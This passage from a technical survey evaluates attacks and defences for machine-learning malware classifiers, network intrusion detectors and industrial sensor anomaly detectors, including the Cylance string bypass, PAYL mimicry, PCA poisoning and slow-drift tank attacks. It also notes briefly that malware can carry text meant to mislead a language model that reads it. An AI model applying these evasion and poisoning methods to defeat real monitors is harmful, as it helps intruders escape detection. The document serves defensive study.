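Attackers can still evade the classifiers. Scano and colleagues' own attack makes fewer and more careful changes, and 46 of 50 apps still worked afterwards. It succeeded 94% of the time against the same classifier, or about 86% after the same correction.

### Strings from a video game

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes an attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that Cylance advertised as using AI. According to the report, the product's neural network used about 7,000 features to give each file a score from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). Many of the features depended on which strings the file contained.

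The product also had a list of exceptions for certain families of programs, including a popular video game. Skylight's researchers guessed that Cylance had added the exception to stop false alarms and had later retrained the network, which then learned to treat the game's strings as a sign that a file was harmless. They added strings from the game to known malware without changing the malicious code. The score of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, went from −852 to +999. The same method worked on all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

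This applies the good-word attack on spam filters to malware. It is more convenient for the attacker here, because extra words at the bottom of a spam message look odd to its reader, while nobody reads the end of a program file.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a warning titled *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The bypass reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center doesn't explain the difference, but it says an attacker would need little effort in either case.

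Cylance also objected to Skylight calling the attack a "universal bypass". According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the company replied that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The attack was not literally universal, since Cylance still detected roughly a tenth of Skylight's larger sample. But one set of strings worked on most files without tailoring, and when Skylight ran modified malware on machines protected by Cylance, no other part of the product stopped it.

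To fix the problem, Cylance added tamper checks to the software that reads the file, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It began sending out the patch within three days and told CERT that the problem was fully fixed. But in September, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition.

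The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings and make similar attacks harder to find. It also judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict attackers more. Later attacks on working files suggest that this structure doesn't restrict attackers enough to stop them.

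### Why malware detectors need retraining

Malware drifts quickly. Li and colleagues used Windows samples from March to December 2024, which came from between 81 and 126 malware families a month. Depending on the month, 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared in the previous month's data. (Some of these may have been old families that had skipped a month.)

McFadden and colleagues measured how seven Android malware classifiers performed as malware changed over time, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The classifiers averaged 80 in the first month after training, but their summary score for the following three years was 27. Malware authors make some of these changes to avoid detection. An ageing classifier is also easier to attack. REPLICANT, a system that learns by trial and error how to disguise malware, succeeded with 70% of samples from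 the year of the classifier's training data and 95% of samples from three years later.

Retraining helps, but somebody has to label the new files by studying the code or running it in a sandbox, so developers try to label only the most informative ones. When McFadden's team retrained the classifiers every month on 400 files chosen because the classifiers were unsure about them, the three-year score rose from 27 to 50, still well below the first month's 80.

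### Two attacks and no shared protection

Li and colleagues asked whether a detector that adapts to drift can also withstand attacks. Their detector converts each file into an image and classifies it with an image network. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from a later month, and tested it on the following month. They did this for five monthly windows, from August to December.

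The first attack, the projected-gradient method, used full knowledge of the model. It worked in feature space, slightly changing every pixel of the picture. The second, MalGuise, used only the detector's scores. It changed real programs by rerouting some of their internal calls and adding instructions that do nothing. The team tried adversarial training against each attack, sometimes altering only the new month's files and sometimes the older ones as well.

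| Training | Picture attack succeeds | File attack succeeds | Recall without attack | Hours per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Altered pictures, old and new | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Altered files, new only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered files, old and new | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each defence worked against its own attack but did not reliably protect against the other. One attack makes tiny changes everywhere in the picture, while the other makes larger changes in a few places, and the detector learned to ignore only the kind it had trained on. When the same attack made pixel changes four times as large, the defence in the second row let 76% through. Training on the larger changes reduced this to 12%, but ordinary recall fell to 57.5%.

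The last row shows a poor trade-off. Adding altered versions of the older malware reduced the file attack's success by another two percentage points, but it took almost 77 times as long as ordinary training and more than halved recall, so the detector missed 69% of malware even without an attack.

The 100% in the first row is less alarming than it sounds, because the attacker needs the model's internals and a picture with every pixel altered would rarely correspond to a program that runs. The 12.9% is more realistic but may be too reassuring, because the same file attack succeeded over 90% of the time against an older network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think their image network is insensitive to small local changes. Their attack tests also used only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught without an attack, sometimes fewer than 100 files in a month, and the rate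 behind the 12.9% varied a lot between months. The drop from 13% to 5% is therefore much less certain than the drop from 100% to 3%.

They suggest running two detectors side by side, one trained for each attack, and raising an alarm if either detects malware. They haven't tested this, and it would probably increase false alarms.

### Fooling the drift detector as well

A drift detector picks out files that look unlike the training data so that a person can examine them. Malware that gets past the classifier may still reach an analyst if it looks unusual. Yang and colleagues tested attacks on a classifier and a drift detector together. Their analyst examined the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection, out of 6,212 in the Windows data and 4,103 in the Android data. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and practised on substitute models.

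One of the drift detectors, CADE, compresses each feature vector so that files of the same class lie close together. For each class it computes

score = |d − m| / (b · m),

where d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance for training files in that class, and b is a constant. A file counts as unusual if even its lower score, of the two for harmless and malicious, is high.

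Larger changes to the malware's features were better at evading the classifier alone. On the Windows data, the attack's success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest. When the malware also had to evade CADE, success could fall once the changes passed a certain size, because the altered features took such extreme values that the malware no longer resembled harmless software or anything else in the training data.

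This didn't hold for Transcendent, a second drift detector, which judges files by their distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious. Large changes could push malware so far onto the harmless side that it looked like a typical harmless program. Attacks were especially effective when Transcendent used the internal layers of an ordinary malware classifier. A drift detector therefore seems to add more protection if it works differently from the classifier it accompanies.

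Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning. The attacker submitted harmless programs containing a particular pattern, so that the retrained classifier would accept malware with the same pattern. Without CADE, 100 of these programs were enough to get 87% to 100% of such malware past the classifier on the Windows data. With CADE in place, adding more poisoned programs could make the attack less successful. The compressing network had to tell all these programs apart, and it made room for them by moving files with the pattern away from the centre of the harmless class. The set-up favoured the attacker in one way, because he supplied every new file in the retraining data. The tests also changed feature vectors instead of actual programs, although on the Windows data they altered only the 17 features considered safe to change.

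Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, made avoiding drift part of the attack's objective. Their attack minimises

L = (loss for the answer "harmless") + α · (difference from the original malware),

where α sets how much weight the second part gets. They tried several measures of difference. To see how visible the attack was, they compared the classifier's scores for the malware before and after it, using a measure called the population stability index. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are negligible and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. The table shows the results with the same maximum change to each feature.

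| Difference that the attack tries to keep small | Malware classified as harmless | Stability index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Between each file's features, as proportions | 52.7% | 0.38 |
| Between whole batches of files | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| Straight-line distance between each file's features | 3.1% | 0.08 |

None of these attacks combined a high success rate with a negligible shift. When the maximum change was doubled, the batch version succeeded 95% of the time, with an index of 0.33. The 3.1% may include no real successes, because it counts all malware that the classifier called harmless after the attack, including files it would have missed anyway. The classifier's accuracy was reported only as over 95%, so ordinary mistakes could explain most of the 3.1%.

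The comparison made drift easier to see than it would be in practice, because every piece of malware in the "after" group had been altered. A real detector also processes harmless programs and other people's malware, and a few altered files among thousands would barely change the overall statistics. Detectors such as CADE avoid this problem by examining files individually. Acharya and Zhang also made the attack easier by letting it change any feature, so it is unclear how much of its success would carry over to working programs.

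### Removing the features that are easy to alter

Cylance's decision to remove its most easily manipulated features has some experimental support. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to alter without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections, and compared them with EMBER's much larger set. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 pieces of malware that each classifier had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

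| Classifier | AUC, EMBER | Attacks resisted, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Attacks resisted, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 81% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 75% | 0.92 | 99% |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 0.93 | 73.5% | 0.76 | 100% |

Both ordinary classifiers combine many decision trees. The smaller set of features made the random forest much more secure and only slightly less accurate.

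The monotonic classifier in the last row has a maliciousness score that is mathematically guaranteed never to fall when a feature's value rises. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, f the classifier's score, and P′ a version of P that the attacker has modified. If the attacker's changes can only raise feature values, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). Malware above the threshold therefore stays above it however much the attacker adds, so adding strings from a video game would not have helped it evade such a classifier.

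The monotonic classifier can't count harmless-looking features in a program's favour, which helps explain the low AUC of 0.76. The guarantee fails if adding content to a file can lower the value of a feature. EMBER includes the proportions of different characters in the file's strings, for example, and adding a lot of one character lowers the proportions of all the others. This is why the monotonic classifier did no better than the ordinary one on EMBER. Even with the 40 chosen features, the guarantee only covers attackers who lack the malware's source code, such as criminals who rent malware rather than write it.

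Gimenez and colleagues also selected features automatically, by keeping only those whose values a collection of known attacks had never lowered. A random forest trained on these features had an AUC of 0.95 and resisted every attack in the test. Automatic selection needs less expertise than choosing features by hand, but a new kind of attack might lower features that the known attacks did not.

### Training on disguised malware

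Adversarial training can use disguised programs instead of altered numbers. McFadden and colleagues trained their seven Android classifiers on malware that REPLICANT had disguised with pieces of harmless apps. After this training, REPLICANT evaded detection only 9.9% of the time, even with full access to the classifier, and a different attack using the same pieces did so 16.3% of the time. The training also lowered the average first-month F1 score from 80 to 75.

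So protection can carry over to a new attack that uses the same kinds of change, but it carries over badly when the attacker gains new ones. In another test, the defender trained with half of the available pieces. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time.

Ordinary retraining can also weaken the protection that adversarial training provides. Over three years, an attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against classifiers that had received adversarial training and no updates, but these classifiers soon became poor at detecting new malware. With monthly updates on ordinary files, the attack's success rate rose to 19.4%. Including disguised malware in each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and detection was almost as good as with normal updates. The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because the attack was fixed at the start and never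 adapted to the updated classifiers.

The disguises may also be less realistic than intended. McFadden's team drew on the 2020 code-transplanting method that produced many broken apps in Scano and colleagues' tests. If some of REPLICANT's apps don't work either, its success rates are too high, and the classifiers were partly trained on threats that don't exist.

### What certificates cover

Certified defences for malware mostly adapt the voting methods developed for images. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) make 50 copies of a file's feature vector, add noise and blank out some groups of features in each copy, and take a vote over the classifier's results. This approach faces the difficulty Gimenez and colleagues raised, that an attacker can make large changes and a guarantee about the feature vector doesn't show which changes to the file the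 classifier can withstand.

Ponte and colleagues describe other methods, which classify pieces of the file itself and take a majority vote. Suppose a detector cuts a program into 20 chunks and 15 look malicious. An attacker who alters four of those can at most reduce the vote to 11 against 9, so the verdict is certain to stand. But if he can also make the file longer, adding 11 harmless-looking chunks to the original 20 would change the vote to 16 to 15 in his favour. Such a certificate is useful against small edits but gives little assurance against an attacker who can add as much as he likes.

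### Several layers of defence

The CERT Coordination Center advised antivirus companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and their customers to check downloads at more than one point, such as the mail server and the computer. The video-game strings fooled Cylance's network because of how that network had been trained, and there is no reason to expect them to affect a signature for Mimikatz.

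Layered detectors do not fail independently. Scano and colleagues' modified apps roughly halved the number of detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with many antivirus products at once, even though the attack had not been designed against most of them. The remaining detections would still warn someone who consults dozens of scanners, but someone who relies on one could easily miss the malware.

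Monitoring a program's behaviour provides a different kind of evidence, since password-stealing malware still has to steal passwords however its code is disguised. But *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on behavioural detectors in which the modified malware kept its original functions in 89% of cases. A language model that reads the code could add another layer, but malware can contain text written to mislead it. Malware that gets past all the checks on a computer usually still has to communicate with its operator, which gives a network monitor another chance to detect it.

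## Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector searches the traffic between machines for signs of a break-in, such as malware fetching instructions, sending out stolen files or logging in to other computers. Traditional detectors rely on signatures, much like antivirus software, while anomaly detectors compare the traffic with a learned profile of normal traffic.

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) illustrates the idea with a chart that plots each network session by its duration and the amount of data it carried. The detector learns where ordinary sessions fall on the chart and scores a new session higher the further it lies from them. Real detectors do the same with many more measurements.

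A high score means only that the session is unusual. When a server copies a terabyte to another building on the first night of a new backup system, the session will probably score very high. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password at ten in the morning and reads a few documents may score very low.

### Why attacks are harder to find than spam

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few organisations used them, while machine learning was doing well at filtering spam, recommending products and reading printed text. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better suited to these tasks because it is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter trains on both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the examples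 cover everything normal.

They gave several reasons why this is so hard in a network. Traffic varies far more than people expect, even within one organisation, and averaging over longer periods to smooth out the variation can hide a short attack. Errors also do far more harm than a poor book recommendation does to a shop. Intrusions are rare enough that most alarms will be false, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can compromise a whole organisation.

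Good test data were also scarce, because organisations won't publish real traffic that contains private messages and passwords. An anomaly detector's alarms also don't show what caused them. When a machine's web traffic no longer fits its profile, an analyst has to work out whether the cause is a break-in or a new program.

Sommer and Paxson were less worried about evasion, because tailoring an attack to a particular detector takes skill and most attackers can find an easier target. That was reasonable for the average attacker, but experiments had already shown that a skilled one needs little information to evade a detector.

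### Mimicry

Mimicry means shaping an intrusion to resemble normal traffic. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, tested it on PAYL, a detector that counts how often each byte value occurs in a packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. Web requests consist mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, while an attack that carries program code contains many other bytes. PAYL computes

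score = sum over all byte values i of |pᵢ − fᵢ| / (σᵢ + α),

where pᵢ is the share of byte i in the packet, fᵢ is its average share in normal packets of the same length, σᵢ is how much that share usually varies, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a byte normally makes up 8% of a packet, give or take 1%, a packet with 12% of it gains about 4 points.

The researchers trained PAYL on two weeks of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech. They then disguised an attack on a Windows media server with an existing tool that makes every copy look different. PAYL gave every copy a score of at least 355 in 1,460-byte packets. A threshold of 82 would have flagged only 1% of normal packets, so PAYL could easily catch these copies.

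The mimicry attack re-encoded the same malicious code so that its byte frequencies matched those of normal traffic. When spread over three packets, it scored below 82 and evaded detection even at a false-positive rate of 10%, which no operator could tolerate. At a rate of 0.1%, where the threshold was 239, it needed only one packet to evade detection. The attacker had to see only 8 to 40 normal packets of the right length to learn a good enough profile of that traffic.

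A version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes did little better. Pair counts describe normal traffic more precisely, but they also vary more between normal packets, so the threshold has to be much higher to avoid false alarms.

Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. To remove that advantage, they suggested counting pairs of bytes separated by a secret, randomly chosen gap, or combining several such counts. Their early results were promising, but they did not report a full test. They also suggested checking whether the content makes sense as a web request or contains executable code. These checks are harder to fool than byte-frequency checks, but slower on a busy network.

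### Gradual poisoning

In mimicry, the attacker alters the attack to fit the detector's existing profile of normal activity. An attacker can also poison the profile before attacking, by shifting what the detector will learn as normal when it retrains.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested attacks on a detector for backbone networks, which connect cities or universities. They used measurements from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The detector recorded the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes.

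These numbers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose there are only two links, and link B always carries about twice as much traffic as link A. On a chart of A against B, normal readings lie near a straight line. If somebody floods a server with traffic through link A, the reading moves off the line and the detector raises an alarm. With 54 links, the detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the readings vary most; four were enough here. If y is a reading and Py is the closest point to it that those four directions can produce, the detector raises an alarm when the squared distance between them, ‖y − Py‖², is too large.

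The attacker controls one site and plans to flood a target along a particular route. For a week beforehand, he sends extra traffic of widely varying volume along that route. PCA models normal traffic using the directions with the most variation, so the extra traffic shifts the model towards this route. When the real flood comes, the traffic no longer deviates far from the model.

On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic on the affected links doubled that, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. A slower attack worked better, with the flood having a 50% chance of going unnoticed when the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks. Growth of that size would be hard to tell from the arrival of a new group of users. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper, describes this trade-off, in which an attacker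 who waits longer needs much less extra traffic.

Using more than four directions did not help, but finding them with a less sensitive method did. PCA measures variation by squaring each deviation, so a few large bursts can outweigh many ordinary readings. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes a robust alternative that measures variation with medians, which a minority of extreme readings can barely move. Under heavy poisoning, the robust detector performed far better than the original, which came close to random guessing.

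A median gives less protection once the attacker supplies a large share of the data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines this problem for a detector that averages recent traffic and accepts anything within a fixed distance of that average. The paper proves that poisoning works well when the attacker is unrestricted, but that the defender can make it arbitrarily difficult by limiting the attacker.

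A simplified calculation shows why. Let the attacker supply a fraction v of the accepted traffic, always at the edge of what the detector allows, while legitimate traffic keeps pulling the average back to its true position. The two pulls balance when the profile has moved by

v · r / (1 − v).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the profile by at most about 0.05r, however long he waits, while one who supplies half can move it by r. Capping how much any one source contributes to retraining is therefore a useful defence, as long as the attacker can't pose as many sources.

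### Harmless-looking connections

Much of today's traffic is encrypted, so a detector on the network often can't read the bytes that PAYL counted. Many newer detectors instead use records of which machines connected to each other, when, and how much data they exchanged. Graph-based detectors treat these records as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. They typically collect the connections from a fixed period, such as an hour, and flag those that don't fit the pattern.

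Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rebuilt five of these detectors and ran them on four public datasets. LANL contains records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including logins by a red team, a group hired to act as intruders. OpTC comes from a simulated company, and CI-2017 from five days in a laboratory with scripted attacks. Campus covers 101 days at a large organisation's internet gateway, with scripted attacks added afterwards.

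They also built GIDS-Lite, a deliberately simple detector for comparison. It has no neural network and applies PCA to basic facts about a connection, such as how often the two machines have been in contact before. The table gives each detector's average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

| Detector | Campus | LANL | CI-2017 | OpTC |
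|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 0.017 | 0.104 | under 0.001 | 0.521 |
| Euler | 0.004 | 0.423 | under 0.001 | 0.133 |
| Pikachu | 0.915 | 0.059 | 0.808 | 0.987 |
| VGRNN | 0.445 | 0.620 | 0.280 | 0.935 |
| Anomal-E | 0.048 | – | 0.605 | – |
| GIDS-Lite | 0.322 | 0.510 | 0.980 | 0.993 |

No detector did well on every dataset. Pikachu was the best on Campus but the worst on LANL. A design that suits one network can be nearly useless on another, so Sommer and Paxson's point about variety evidently still holds. More complex detectors weren't reliably better either. GIDS-Lite came first on two datasets and took under two minutes, while Pikachu took up to 17 hours.

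However, GIDS-Lite's win on OpTC means little, because 97.6% of the events in its test period were attacks, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.976. Even the worst possible ranking of that mix would score above Euler's 0.133, so the detectors can't all have been tested on the same mix of events. Small differences between rows therefore deserve little weight.

Zhao and Hassan then tested evasion on the three detectors that allowed it. The attacker already controls a machine inside the network and makes a few extra, innocent-looking connections around each hostile one. These change the pattern that the detector compares the hostile connection with, so the hostile connection no longer stands out. An attempt counted as a success only if the detector also missed the extra connections. The table shows how many hostile connections each detector caught without evasion, and what share of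 those the attacker could then hide.

| Detector and dataset | Caught without evasion | Hidden with 2 extra connections | Hidden with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 of 440 (80%) | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 407 of 466 (87%) | 95% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 of 428 (87%) | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 of 1,080 (98%) | 14% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 of 1,080 (98%) | 32% | 100% |
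| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 of 96 (100%) | 12.5% | 90% |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 of 215 (67%) | 0% | 0% |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 of 119 (3%) | 100% | 100% |

In the other four combinations, the detector caught nothing to begin with. All three detectors missed all 355 hostile connections on Campus, and Euler also missed all 76 on CI-2017.

Two extra connections are very few among millions, so a limit on traffic volume would not stop this. Choosing the right two is harder, and the attacker in this test did so with white-box access, by following the detector's gradient. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary intruder could do, although Zhao and Hassan point to an earlier black-box attack that worked on LANL. Argus on CI-2017 is a puzzling exception, since even 50 extra connections hid none of its 145 detections.

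This attack doesn't apply to GIDS-Lite, but another does, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers describing a connection. A change of two standard units cut recall by 78 percentage points on CI-2017, where GIDS-Lite had done so well, but by only one point on Campus. The attack was harder when the attacker could change only the two machines' contact history. GIDS-Lite also relies on ordinary PCA, the method that Rubinstein's team poisoned, though Zhao and Hassan did not test poisoning.

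### Altered traffic records

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested classifiers, which train on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. She trained fifteen models on 6.3 million traffic records, of which 18% were attacks of twenty types. She used a standard software library to run eight evasion methods against one of the models, a neural network, and then tried the altered records on the other fourteen, as an attacker would after practising on a substitute model.

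The table shows six of the models and the average of all fifteen. The last two columns are calculated from other figures in the paper and could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Recall, unaltered attacks | False-positive rate | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97% | 1% | 71% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 97% | 1% | 52% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 98% | 6% | 25% |
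| Multilayer perceptron (small neural network) | 91% | 1% | 32% |
| The network the attacks were built on | 92% | 2% | 82% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 5% | 72% |
| Average of fifteen | 87% | 9% | 56% |

(The paper's abstract gives an average of 41% for altered attacks missed, but the results for individual models fit the 56% that it reports elsewhere.)

Good results on ordinary data were a poor predictor of resistance to attack, as with the maximum-entropy spam filter. The random forest was among the best models before the attack but one of the easiest to fool. LightGBM looks much safer, but some of that may come from flagging more traffic in general, since its false-positive rate was several times higher. The multilayer perceptron resisted almost as well without the extra false alarms, but it missed more ordinary attacks.

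Alatawi compared three defences. Letting nine of the models vote, or training another model to combine their answers, barely helped, and the combined systems still missed 52% to 60% of altered attacks. The third defence, adversarial training, reduced the average miss rate from 56% to 25%. It let through only 3% to 5% of the records altered by some methods, but 44% of those altered by one black-box method.

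The third defence combined many adversarially trained copies of LightGBM and missed 3% of altered attacks. It caught every record altered by seven of the eight methods and missed 27% of those altered by the black-box method. Its balanced accuracy, which averages recall over normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks, was 0.98.

That 3% is probably too optimistic, because the defence trained on the same eight methods it was tested against, and nobody adapted the attack to it. Another of Alatawi's classifiers could tell with 97% accuracy which method had altered a record, so each method evidently leaves recognisable traces. The defence may have learned to spot those traces instead of becoming harder to fool.

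The attacks were also easier than real ones because they altered records in feature space and did not generate traffic. Some altered records may therefore describe connections that no program could make. The study is good evidence that detectors share weaknesses, but we can't infer from it how often an intruder could exploit them.

### How benchmarks flatter detectors

Both studies depend on public datasets, and small choices in how researchers use them can greatly change the results. The simplest problem is that attacks are more common in these datasets than in real traffic. Attacks made up 18% of Alatawi's records, so precision on such data is a poor guide to precision in use.

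The way researchers split the data can also make detection too easy. Alatawi picked her test records at random, so records from the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. Zhao and Hassan kept their data in chronological order because a detector in use has to recognise future attacks. Labels can be wrong as well. CI-2017 is a corrected version of an older dataset in which other researchers had found many errors.

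Detection results can also depend heavily on how the threshold is chosen. Pikachu's original procedure sets the threshold using the correct labels for the test period, which nobody would have in practice. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold beforehand, Pikachu's recall on CI-2017 fell by 84 percentage points, and the share of attack campaigns it detected on LANL fell from 60% to zero. Argus and Euler base their thresholds on a random sample. Over ten runs that differed only in the sample, Euler's recall on Campus varied by 70 percentage points.

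A detector's score can depend heavily on how its input data is prepared. Argus scored 0.760 on OpTC when each graph covered six minutes and 0.033 when each covered two and a half hours. VGRNN's score on LANL rose from 0.002 to 0.620 when it received the records in a common format instead of its own. Results from two papers on the same dataset therefore may not be comparable, and a researcher who tries several settings and publishes only the best result can make almost any detector look good.

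Sommer and Paxson's complaint about data is only partly out of date. Researchers now have records from real networks with human intruders, which are much better than the simulated traffic of the 1990s. But Zhao and Hassan warn against treating any of their four datasets as a stand-in for real use, and two of the four contain only scripted attacks.

### Narrower goals, human review and rules

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for one specific activity rather than "attacks" in general. Euler, for example, looks for lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to log in to others. With a specific target, developers can work out which records should reveal the activity, and an analyst who gets an alarm knows what to check. Choosing a specific target helps much less against evasion, since five extra connections were enough to hide everything Euler had caught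 on LANL.

Errors are as serious a problem for intrusion detectors as they were in 2010. Human reviewers can discard false alarms, but only as many as they have time to read. When GIDS-Lite is set to flag 1% of harmless events, it catches 94% of the attacks in CI-2017, 62% in LANL, 9% in Campus and none in OpTC. At 0.1%, or a thousand false alarms per million harmless events, it catches 34% in LANL and under 4% in each of the others.

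Reviewers may also get the alarm late. The detectors in Zhao and Hassan's study all had to collect a batch of traffic before they could raise an alarm, and the median wait was 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for investigating a break-in afterwards, but it's too slow to stop one that takes ten minutes. The study did not test whether analysts could understand the alarms. Zhao and Hassan expect alarms to get harder to understand as a score comes to depend on many connections over time, so it is probably as hard as ever for analysts to get from "unusual" to an explanation of what happened.

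Signature rules can make up for some of these weaknesses when the attack is known. A rule identifies the attack it detects, works immediately and rarely raises false alarms if it is specific enough. The attack that Fogla's team hid from PAYL used a known vulnerability and had to begin with a particular 99-byte request, so a rule written for that request might well have caught it. This isn't guaranteed, because attackers can vary parts of a request, and the part that must stay the same may also occur in harmless traffic.

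Sommer and Paxson suggested using machine learning to find which features separate an attack from normal traffic, and then writing rules for an ordinary detector based on those features. An analyst can read such a rule and see why it raised an alarm, and harmless-looking traffic can't gradually retrain it.

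## Anomaly detectors on physical sensors

An intruder who gets past the network monitor at a waterworks can reach the controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and chemical dosing. Controllers act on sensor readings, and operators watch the same readings. If the intruder can falsify the reading of a tank's level, the controller may overfill the tank while operators see a normal level.

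Anomaly detectors can watch these readings too. They have an advantage over detectors that watch network traffic, because physical processes are much more regular. Adding 10 litres of water to a straight-sided tank always raises the level by the same amount, whereas nobody can say exactly how much data an office should send on a Tuesday morning.

### Forecasts and residuals

Most of these detectors forecast the next reading and compare it with the one that arrives. The gap is called the residual:

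r(t) = reported reading − forecast.

The forecast can come from a physical equation or from a model trained on past readings. A large residual means something is wrong with the sensor, the equipment or the forecast.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual is above a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than nearly all ordinary errors, so the test ignores anything smaller, however long it lasts. The cumulative-sum test adds up the residuals instead:

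S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b),

with an alarm when S passes a threshold τ. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average ordinary residual, so S normally stays close to zero.

Suppose a sensor reports a tank's level every minute, b is 0.5 cm, τ is 3 cm, and the single-residual test has a threshold of 2.5 cm. The sensor develops a fault and starts to drift by 2 cm a minute. The single-residual test never raises an alarm, but S goes from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5 cm, exceeding τ and triggering an alarm in the third minute.

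### A slow drift in a water tank

An attacker who knows b can avoid exceeding it. Suppose the tank has a base of 2 square metres, with 30 litres a minute flowing in and 20 flowing out. The extra 10 litres raise the water by 0.5 cm a minute. The attacker freezes the reported level, so the reading falls behind the real level at that rate.

The detector receives both flow readings, so its forecast is always the last reported level plus 0.5 cm. The next reported level is 0.5 cm below the forecast, so S = max(0, 0 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0. This repeats every minute because each forecast starts from the last false reading. After two hours, S is still zero and the reading is wrong by 60 cm.

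The physics in this forecast is correct, but the detector applies it to only one minute at a time. Over the whole two hours, 3,600 litres flowed in and 2,400 flowed out:

expected rise = (total inflow − total outflow) / area of the base = 1.2 m³ / 2 m² = 60 cm.

The reported rise is zero, so this check finds the entire error.

Flow meters also have errors. If each could be wrong by 1%, the two totals could be off by 36 and 24 litres, enough to explain a gap of 3 cm but not one of 60 cm. To stay within that margin, the attacker would have to slow down to 0.025 cm a minute, a twentieth of his original speed. He could still reach 60 cm in 40 hours, because a constant meter error also adds up, so the margin grows with time. Operators should therefore occasionally measure the real level by other means.

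### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

Recall can't be used to compare detectors against this attacker, because he knows the forecast, the test and the threshold, and never crosses the threshold, so recall is zero wherever the operator sets it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring how much damage he can do instead. They plot how far he can push an important quantity per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold limits the damage but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison sets the detectors to the same false alarm rate.

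In the tank example, an attacker facing the cumulative-sum test can use up the whole threshold in one jump and then add b at every reading. After n readings the error is at most τ + n·b, which comes to 63 cm after two hours. Against the single-residual test, the attacker could add 2.5 cm every minute, or 3 metres in the same time.

Urbina and colleagues ran attacks of this kind at a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore. One of its tanks signalled "high" at 80 cm and overflowed at 110 cm, so the attacker needed an undetected error of 30 cm to spill water. Their 20 attacks lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-residual test prevented a spill only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented a spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, which is still eight or nine a day. That average comes from eight hours of normal operation,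 so it is probably based on about three alarms.

More accurate forecasts also slow the attacker down. At another stage of the plant, acid controls the water's pH, and a pH below 5 damages the equipment. Against two of the forecasting models, the attacker could lower the pH that far in under three minutes. Against the most detailed model he needed more than five minutes, but he could eventually succeed against every model.

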